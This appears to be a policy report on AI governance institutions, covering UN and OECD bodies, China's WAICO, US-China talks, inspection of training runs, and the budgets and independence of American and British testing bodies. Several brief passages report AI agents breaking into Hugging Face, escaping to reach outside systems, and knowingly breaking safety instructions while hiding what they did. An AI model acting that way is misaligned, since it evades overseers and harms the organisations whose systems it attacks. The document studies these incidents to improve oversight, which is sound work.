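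In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the first of its shorter briefs, on the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long expected to precede a loss of control: a model has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. All three were present in a real system that summer. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel published the brief about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is very fast for the United Nations.

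The two groups do much of the same work, summarising research on what models can do and how they fail. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. But the panel covers seven fields, including economics, health, human rights and children's safety, while the International AI Safety Report covers only the risks of general-purpose AI and can examine them in more depth. The report is the better starting point for an official who wants to know whether models help people build weapons. A finance minister whose country has no AI developers would probably get more from the panel, and that country would have had a vote on creating it.

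Some of this duplication is useful. When two groups with different sponsors reach the same conclusion, governments find it harder to dismiss as the view of one bloc. However, both groups want the same few hundred experts and Bengio leads both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Neither group can demand a company's logs or an unreleased model, so both depend on what others publish.

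Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that the panel will lose its authority unless it balances governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities with the freedom from political influence that scientists need to be credible. The brief on Hugging Face was an early test of that balance, because it criticised an American company's practices while the American government opposed the panel's existence.

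### Testers who compare methods

The institutes that test models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as the names of the British and American institutes already did. It describes the network's work quite accurately, since members compare ways of measuring models and leave each government to decide how to act on the results.

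They do this mainly through joint tests. After a first trial on one of Meta's open models, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated about 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied by language, as did the reliability of the AI models that the testers used to judge the answers.

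An unreliable automated judge can make a model look less safe than it is. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu, and the judge classifies 98% of English answers correctly but only 90% of Telugu ones. The measured refusal rate would be about 93% in English (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02) and 86% in Telugu (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). A tester might report a seven-point safety gap even though the model refuses equally often in both languages. Members can catch this error only if people who speak each language check a sample of the judge's decisions, which is a good reason to have Kenya and Singapore in the group as well as the countries with large developers.

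A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models.

The network gives no member a right of access to anyone's models. It also leaves out China, though the British and American institutes keep testing Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese laboratory that used the same methods could help settle disputes about the results, but some members would worry about showing a rival what they test for.

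### A UN conference and a questionnaire for companies

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will hold the second in New York in May 2027. Governments can compare policies there and hear from the scientific panel, but the meeting can't adopt binding rules. It also leaves little time for negotiation, since five-minute speeches from all 193 UN members would take about 16 hours.

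China wants the UN to be "the main channel" for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Because of this disagreement, the Dialogue is unlikely to produce more than summaries for some time, but it does give a hearing to governments that have no place in other forums. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich countries belonged to all of them.

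The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. By that October they had produced 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting framework to go with the code. A company answers a standard set of questions about how it identifies risks, tests its models and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round.

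All participating companies answer the same questions, so a customer or journalist can see that one uses outside testers and another doesn't mention any. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and companies may decline to take part. The European AI Office asks about similar subjects and can fine a developer for a false reply. The framework is most useful in countries with no law like the EU's, such as Japan, where officials can point companies to a questionnaire their government helped to write.

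### The only treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, started negotiating an AI treaty in spring 2022. The treaty, a framework convention on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, notes that states outside Europe can join the Council's treaties, so a regional body can write law with global reach.

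The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign the AI treaty, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. Australia, Canada and Mexico had joined the negotiations but did not sign at first. Canada and Japan signed in early 2025.

A signature only signals that a government intends to join. The convention comes into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025, more than a year after the signing ceremony, it still lacked those ratifications. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention, whose text is in the Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The EU's ratification would count towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The United States signed the convention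 under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify it under President Trump.

Even in force, the convention would place its clearest duties on governments. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's text requires each party to apply the convention to AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting on their behalf. For everything else that companies do, a party must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare how it intends to do so. The treaty would therefore cover a police force's use of biased face recognition, but a government could choose a light approach to a company that trains a frontier model.

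The exemptions matter even more for severe risks. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, as long as they respect international law, and national defence is outside the treaty altogether. Governments insisted on this because few of them would let other countries examine their intelligence services. These exemptions would apply to the NSA's tests of covered frontier models, and might apply to most government work on AI that can attack networks or design weapons. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. That exception might bring an escape like the one in Australia under the treaty, though a lawyer would first have to show how an incident involving a statistics server could interfere with human rights.

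Each party to the convention must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the parties. The conference can discuss a party's poor record but can't fine anyone, and the convention has no court of its own. For a country with no AI law, the duty to create an overseer may be the convention's most valuable part.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Over the following year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters.

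WAICO had 37 members by August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but no EU country. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. National population figures add up to closer to two-fifths of the world's people, and more than 40% of those live in China. Kenya also belongs to the network of testing institutes, so a country can evidently belong to both.

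A Council of member states takes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The organisation has three priorities: helping poorer countries build skills and gain access to AI, matching countries that need AI services with those that supply them, and supporting the UN's work. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement calls for AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair". However, none of the priorities involves testing models or receiving incident reports.

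WAICO is attractive to governments that feel left out. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the launch and said that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A health ministry that gets affordable models and trained staff from Shanghai benefits this year, while most safety declarations bring it no such immediate gain. SESEC asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese standards along with Chinese technology. Those standards set exact pass marks for content but none for catastrophic misuse.

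The organisation has produced little so far because it is still being set up. In early November, China became the first of the 38 founding members at the time to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

### Washington and Beijing

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an understanding between those two governments could do more than a declaration by 90 others. Their officials met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

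At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The former US officials in Chow's article support the talks mainly because the US could learn what progress China is making and where China is vulnerable. Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity to learn about the US, which gives both sides a reason to attend the talks but not to be candid in them.

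China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of wider trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month Trump received Xi in Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that some experts thought these steps important. The two governments' published texts are nearly identical, but the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI" (passages quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

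US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a notable change, since Chinese institutes are outside the network where such exchanges normally happen.

The channel has been compared to the nuclear hotline of 1963. An annex to the hotline agreement specified the teleprinters and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. But a week after his speech, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

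These details determine whether a warning arrives in time. If an American agent escaped and started breaking into Chinese banks, the official on duty in Washington would have to hear about it from the developer, then decide whether it was serious enough to report. Reporting it would mean admitting that an American system was attacking China, so the official might want the White House's permission first. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. A written threshold for reporting and a rehearsed message would save hours at each of these steps.

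Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that this applied to "any military decisions", but elsewhere he mentioned only "major" actions and operations. The narrower version might allow a drone to choose a single target by itself. Neither version includes a way to check compliance, and nobody outside an army can easily tell whether a person approved a strike. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

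### Nuclear, aviation and climate models

None of these bodies can inspect a developer or stop a training run. Many people have proposed a body that could, usually citing as a model an institution that governs another dangerous technology.

The leaders of OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies use them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea a few weeks later. The UN's advisory body on AI did not recommend a new agency in its 2024 final report, but thought that one with powers to verify and enforce might become necessary if the risks grew.

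Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, prefer to model AI governance on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines. It can't ground aircraft, but individual countries act on poor oversight. If US officials judge that a country supervises its airlines badly, those airlines can't add flights to the United States. Under their AI proposal, an international organisation would certify countries in a similar way. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

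Under this arrangement, auditors don't have to handle secret weights, because they examine the national supervisor's laws, staff and records. Countries also have an incentive to comply, as long as the members' markets are large enough. But the United States currently has no federal law on frontier models to audit, so other countries would have to stop buying American AI or admit that the certificate didn't matter.

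The approach used for climate change is the easiest to copy, and governments have largely copied it for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research and leaves policy to governments, much as the UN's AI panel does. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. But a full cycle of IPCC reports takes five years or more, long enough for a frontier AI model to become obsolete. The AI panel gave up some of the political backing that comes with line-by-line approval so that it could report faster.

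### What an AI inspectorate would inspect

IAEA inspectors mostly check quantities. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors weigh the material, attach seals and install cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Plutonium is hard to make and can't be copied, so if some is missing from one building, it must be somewhere else.

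A model's weights have none of these properties. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place, so an inspector who found that file would learn very little about whether the weights had been stolen.

Chips are a better candidate. An AI chip of the type Nvidia sold in 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 30,000 chips working for more than three months. With their cooling, these chips draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. A company would find it hard to hide this from a country with satellites and access to electricity bills.

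However, counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. The same 30,000 chips could be training a frontier model or forecasting the weather. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests checking with software built into each chip, which would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep training records detailed enough to prove to an inspector how each snapshot was produced. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

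Inspectors could check a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country declares three million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check snapshots from 300 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one chip used for that run. If the country keeps those 30,000 chips in a building it never declared, the chance is zero. Inspections therefore depend on tracking chips, which is getting harder. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the American chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own.

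A system like this could enforce a limit on the size of training runs. It would not have caught the 2026 incidents, which happened while developers were running and testing models they had already trained. To prevent those, inspectors would have needed to check network restrictions and monitoring inside the companies, week after week. Evaluators now do something similar inside Anthropic, at the company's invitation. The system also could not control the use of open-weight models, since anyone can run one on far fewer chips than it took to train.

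### Who would let the inspectors in

The IAEA's history is less encouraging than people who cite it tend to assume. The agency opened in 1957, but most countries had no duty to accept full inspections until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspectors, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb.

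The United States and China would have the position in AI that the nuclear powers have under the IAEA. An AI inspectorate with the same terms would inspect countries such as Kenya and Portugal thoroughly, but would hardly inspect the countries that train frontier models. To be useful, it would have to start with the American and Chinese governments, which have the most to hide and need outside help the least.

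The American government would probably refuse. In September 2026 it asked two companies to withhold unreleased models from British government testers, even though Britain is one of its closest allies. An international team might include Chinese citizens. IAEA members may reject individual inspectors, but if the United States used a similar right to reject every Chinese inspector, it could expect China to reject American ones. Bessent has also said that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China stresses national sovereignty in its AI proposals, which is hard to reconcile with surprise visits to its data centres. Developers in both countries would also fear for their trade secrets.

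The United States and China might still agree to something narrower. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived for years outside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries did this without a world agency, although they were much more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. It helped that both wanted the limit that the inspectors were checking. The United States and China have not agreed on a limit for AI, so they would first have to negotiate one. Developers' proposals for limits, such as OpenAI's, might eventually give them something to discuss.

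### One body or several

GPPi describes the present arrangement as fragmented and politically charged. Small countries have the strongest complaint. A foreign ministry with two people working on AI can't follow all of the UN panel, the OECD, the Council of Europe and WAICO, so it misses meetings where others settle definitions it will later have to use. Large countries and companies can take a proposal to whichever body is most likely to accept it. A single organisation would give everyone the same agenda and one place to complain.

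Supporters of several bodies reply that a single one would probably be weak or lack major members. Cihon, Maas and Kemp's concern that institutions can be slow and brittle applies more among countries than within one, because almost any major power can block a change to a treaty. Keohane and Victor (2011) argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* that loosely linked agreements can adapt better than one comprehensive treaty when states' interests differ widely, as they do on AI. The United States opposes the UN panel but helped found the network of testing institutes. China is outside the network but takes part in the UN's work and holds talks with the United States. If governments merged these bodies and talks into one organisation, at least one of the two countries would probably stay out, and the others would lose the contact they have with it now.

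Overlap therefore does little harm in science and testing, where a second opinion has some value, but it does much more harm when governments need warnings. A government whose hospitals are under attack needs to hear from whoever knows about it, and when eight bodies have different members, a country may be left off the list of those warned. Australia belongs to the network of institutes, attended Bletchley and helped negotiate the European convention, but it still learned of the break-in from an email to a general mailbox.

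Nuclear safety offers a good precedent for a global agreement to warn other countries about AI accidents. The Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect a month later. If an accident may affect other countries, the state where it happened must tell them what happened, where and when, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty requires no inspections, and the United States, China and the Soviet Union all joined.

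An equivalent for AI would have obliged the American government to warn Australia about the Medicare portal. But American officials could have given that warning only if OpenAI had told them first, and no federal law required the company to do so.

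## Judging whether an institution can do its job

An official who receives a warning about a dangerous model has to decide how far to trust the institution that sent it. Legislators face a similar decision when an institution asks for more money or a new power. An institution's name and mandate show only that someone assigned it the job. Outsiders can learn much about whether it can do that job from budgets, laws, job advertisements and committee hearings. The table lists six things to check.

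| Check | Evidence to look for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Money | What the institution spent last year and what the legislature has approved for next year | A large announced total with no period attached |
| Staff | The number of people who can run and test a frontier model, and how many left in the past year | A single headcount that mixes testers with policy and press staff |
| Leadership | A permanent head with time for the job | An acting head who also runs something else |
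| Independence | Written rules on who sees findings before publication and on staff ties to developers | Informal instructions from politicians or companies |
| Legal authority | The clause of a law that lets it demand a model, a document or a halt | Talk of "close partnership" in place of a clause |
| Outside scrutiny | An auditor or committee that can call for papers and gets prompt answers | Reports stop and nobody explains why |

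How much each check matters depends on the institution's job. A regulator can do little without legal authority, while a testing institute can work well for years without it if developers cooperate. Both need skilled staff. The US car regulator does well on law and scrutiny but has lost about a quarter of its staff.

### Budgets and headcounts

The US testing centre, CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British institute's budget at about $80 million. The table compares them with three other bodies in 2026, although no two figures cover quite the same things.

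| Institution | Money | Staff | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, United States | Up to $10 million | "Tiny", in the words of ABC News | The most that Congress let the centre have in fiscal year 2026 |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | The money is an estimate from the one-eighth ratio |
| AI Office, European Union | Part of the European Commission's budget | About 140, with 36 in the unit that evaluates models | The total is from early 2026 and the unit's size from August; other staff work on policy and support for industry |
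| Canadian AI Safety Institute | About $7 million | Mostly researchers at other institutions | A yearly average of the C$50 million promised over five years in 2024, including research funding |
| NHTSA, the US car regulator | $15.7 million for enforcement programmes | 590 | The money is a small part of the agency's budget; the staff figure covers all its work |

If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and equipment, $10 million pays for 33 specialists and leaves nothing for computing. With $80 million, an institute could employ 100 specialists and have $50 million left for computing, grants and other staff. Britain spends close to the $84 million a year that IFP thought the American centre needed. IFP put the centre's budget at about $15 million, so the $10 million figure may leave out money from elsewhere in NIST. Either way, the centre has less than a fifth of what IFP recommended.

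An institution with enough money can still struggle to hire, because developers pay much more than governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower salaries. An auditor should therefore ask about vacancies and departures as well as headcount. Who leaves can matter more than how many, because a team of 100 could cope with losing five people but would have to stop testing for biological weapons risks if it lost the only two who understand the subject.

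Funding announcements need the same care. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the British institute an additional £120 million but did not say over what period. The institute's existing budget is roughly £60 million a year. The new money would triple that budget if the institute spent it all in one year, but would increase it by only half if it were spread evenly over four years.

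### An American centre without a permanent director

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official described his appointment as interim from the start, which makes his departure less alarming. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks". Almost 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that the centre still did not have one.

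An acting head can sign papers and keep existing projects going, but one who also runs a national standards agency has a harder time negotiating access with developers or fighting for a budget. The vacancy came at a bad time, because the government was settling its secret framework for reviewing models and the summer's escapes had made companies' testing a public issue.

The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models perform. Its assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 date from July. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and they had not resumed by 8 November. The centre has continued to issue guidance, such as its draft on measuring uplift. This guidance helps developers test their own models but does not let outsiders compare models, as the assessments did.

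### Closeness to the president

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because even a well-run laboratory can't do much about a dangerous model if nobody in power listens to it. CAISI had few obvious allies in the White House when it lost two directors in four months.

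Britain's institute also works close to the head of government, in the Cabinet Office. On 29 November its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the dangers of advanced AI. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and published it. Being close to the prime minister gave the institute more weight. In Washington, similar closeness has coincided with a halt in publication. The reported dates suggest the halt came first, so the reporting line may not have caused it, but with both in place outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is interfering.

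An informal arrangement is also harder to check than a formal one, because no document specifies what the White House may ask for or change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics partly addresses this problem by announcing the dates of its monthly jobs reports in advance, so people notice if one fails to appear. President Trump dismissed the bureau's head in August 2025 after a weak report, but the next month's figures came out on schedule. A similar timetable for model assessments would help protect the findings, though it might not protect the head of the institution from dismissal.

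### A statute and a budget for CAISSI

No law requires the United States to have a testing centre. The Commerce Department created the current one and has renamed it twice, and a future secretary could close it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre by statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a secretary could still deprive the centre of resources or appoint a weak director, but only Congress could abolish it. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

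The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but the centre would get no money until Congress provided it in a separate spending law. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre's work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum and promised to settle the amount later.

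Twenty million dollars would double the centre's current budget but would still be less than a quarter of IFP's estimate. The cap could matter as much as the money, because a centre that can't hire more specialists has to spend extra funds on contractors, some of whom also work for developers.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion in total and includes AI among the research that NIST and two other agencies should pursue. This general support does not guarantee the centre any funding. The centre's present budget is about one eight-thousandth of the bill, so legislators could double it without noticeably affecting any other programme, or just as easily overlook it. The centre's own line in the final law will show how much it receives.

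Obernolte has also worked on a broader draft that would give the centre a legal basis and pre-empt many state AI laws. Almost everyone on both sides of the committee can agree on a testing centre, but they are divided over pre-emption. Combining the two might help pre-emption pass, but it could also leave the centre without a legal basis for years.

### Britain has the money but no right of access

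The UK's AI Security Institute looks much stronger on money, staff and leadership, but it is a directorate of a ministry, so it has no statute of its own either. Ministers moved it to the Cabinet Office in 2026 and could move or shrink it again without asking Parliament to repeal a law. The institute also has no legal right to see a model.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the institute's work "invaluable" but notes that the institute "is not a regulator". The report says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about safety. The company now has the final say in such a disagreement, however good the institute's evidence is.

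The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table sorts them by whether a larger budget for the institute would help.

| What is missing | The committee's gaps | Would more money for the institute help? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits | Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | No, because ministers and Parliament have to choose them |
| Powers over developers | Access to models, compulsory incident reports, a power to halt a release | No, because these need legislation |
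| Proof of safety | Independent checks of companies' claims, safety evidence before release, controls on training and internal use, stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Partly, because the institute could check more evidence but still could not demand it |
| Protection for people | Liability and redress, protection for whistleblowers | No |

October's £120 million therefore addresses only a small part of the problem. The MPs want decisions about acceptable risk to stay with a government that answers to Parliament. An institute can estimate how much a model raises the chance of a successful attack on a hospital, but its scientists have no special authority to decide how much extra risk patients should bear.

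The committee suggests five approaches: laws aimed at known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It thinks each has limits on its own and asks the government to explain how they would fit together. The duty to prevent harm could cover dangers that legislators have not foreseen. American car law has a general duty of this kind, and it led to more recalls in 2025 than the detailed standards did. But a regulator, NHTSA, enforces that duty, and Britain has no equivalent body for frontier models.

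### The government's answer so far

By convention, ministers reply to a Commons committee within two months, which would mean mid-January 2027. Their earlier statements suggest they will be cautious. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced this by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power either.

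In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the AI Security Institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use. This approach leaves unreleased frontier models without a regulator. The government's tone had softened by September 2026, when the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to committee chair Liam Byrne that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

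The AI Security Institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that they were "highly uncertain" but believed "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also noted that companies now use AI to build their next models, which seems to be speeding up development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), present safety methods have "significant limitations", and the institute has no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

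Burnham responded with four principles. Humans should keep control of AI at every level. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, perhaps based inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. Governments should seek the greatest benefit from AI while limiting the danger. Byrne told the prime minister that these echoed the committee's report, and the second and third match two of the gaps it identified. But Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and hopes for an international agreement in 2027. Such an agreement would not by itself give the institute a right to see models. Parliament could create that right for the British market without waiting for the G20.

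### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes AI regulation as fragmented in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee called in September for a new oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain, from the companies that train models to those that use them.

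Ministers could instead give such powers to the AI Security Institute, which already has the experts. The main objection is that developers would be even more guarded with a tester that could fine them than with one that only had a legal right of access.

Separation also protects the tester's judgement. A regulator that has approved a model has a reason to play down later evidence that the model is dangerous, because that evidence makes its decision look bad. American aviation avoids this problem by dividing the work. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly so that it could criticise the department's own safety regulators. The department must answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons if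 it refuses one.

When one body tests models and another regulates developers, the regulator may lack the expertise to understand the tester's findings, or may ignore them. Governments would also have to recruit two teams from the same small group of specialists. The EU combined the jobs in its AI Office, which can examine a model and then use the same evidence to begin proceedings. That should be faster, but developers know that anything they show the Office could count against them.

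The aviation arrangement seems the better fit for Britain because the institute already exists and developers already work with it. A separate regulator could have the power to require a test and halt a release, and could pay the institute to run the test. A deadline for answering the institute's warnings would matter as much as the new powers, because without one, a well-staffed institute could warn about a dangerous model and a powerful regulator could still take no action.

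### Do testers go easy on the companies they depend on?

Worries about the British institute's dependence began soon after it was founded. The Lords communications committee warned in February 2024 of a "real and growing" risk that companies would capture their regulators, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Computer Weekly noted that MPs were concerned later that year by reports that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. In autumn 2026 the White House put the institute's access in doubt again for 17 days.

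A tester that depends on developers can favour them without lying, for example by giving a helpful developer longer to fix a problem, choosing a milder headline, or publishing an average that hides the worst model. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines a stronger form of dependence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

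The comparison is imperfect because taxpayers fund the British institute. But developers can still withhold models and choose whether to renew an agreement. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the factories' control over pay. It still supports having a second team repeat some tests, which would catch a biased result whatever its cause.

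The institute's unflattering findings about Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 give little sign that it is soft on developers, and its letter to Burnham did not reassure him about the industry's methods either. But a warning about the whole industry does less damage to its relations with developers than a warning that delays one company's launch. A public dispute with a developer over a profitable model that is about to go on sale would be a harder test.

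Legal powers would reduce this dependence but not end it. The US Federal Aviation Administration had ample authority over Boeing, but it delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, partly because they had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with the right to access every model could make the same mistake if only the developers' engineers knew how to test the models.

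Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits provide good tools at low cost, but the lab's scientists may hesitate to criticise the companies that supply them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised a more personal conflict in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. Onwurah asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step out of particular decisions. The same question is useful for judging any institution's conflict-of-interest rules, because rules that never disqualify anyone offer little protection.

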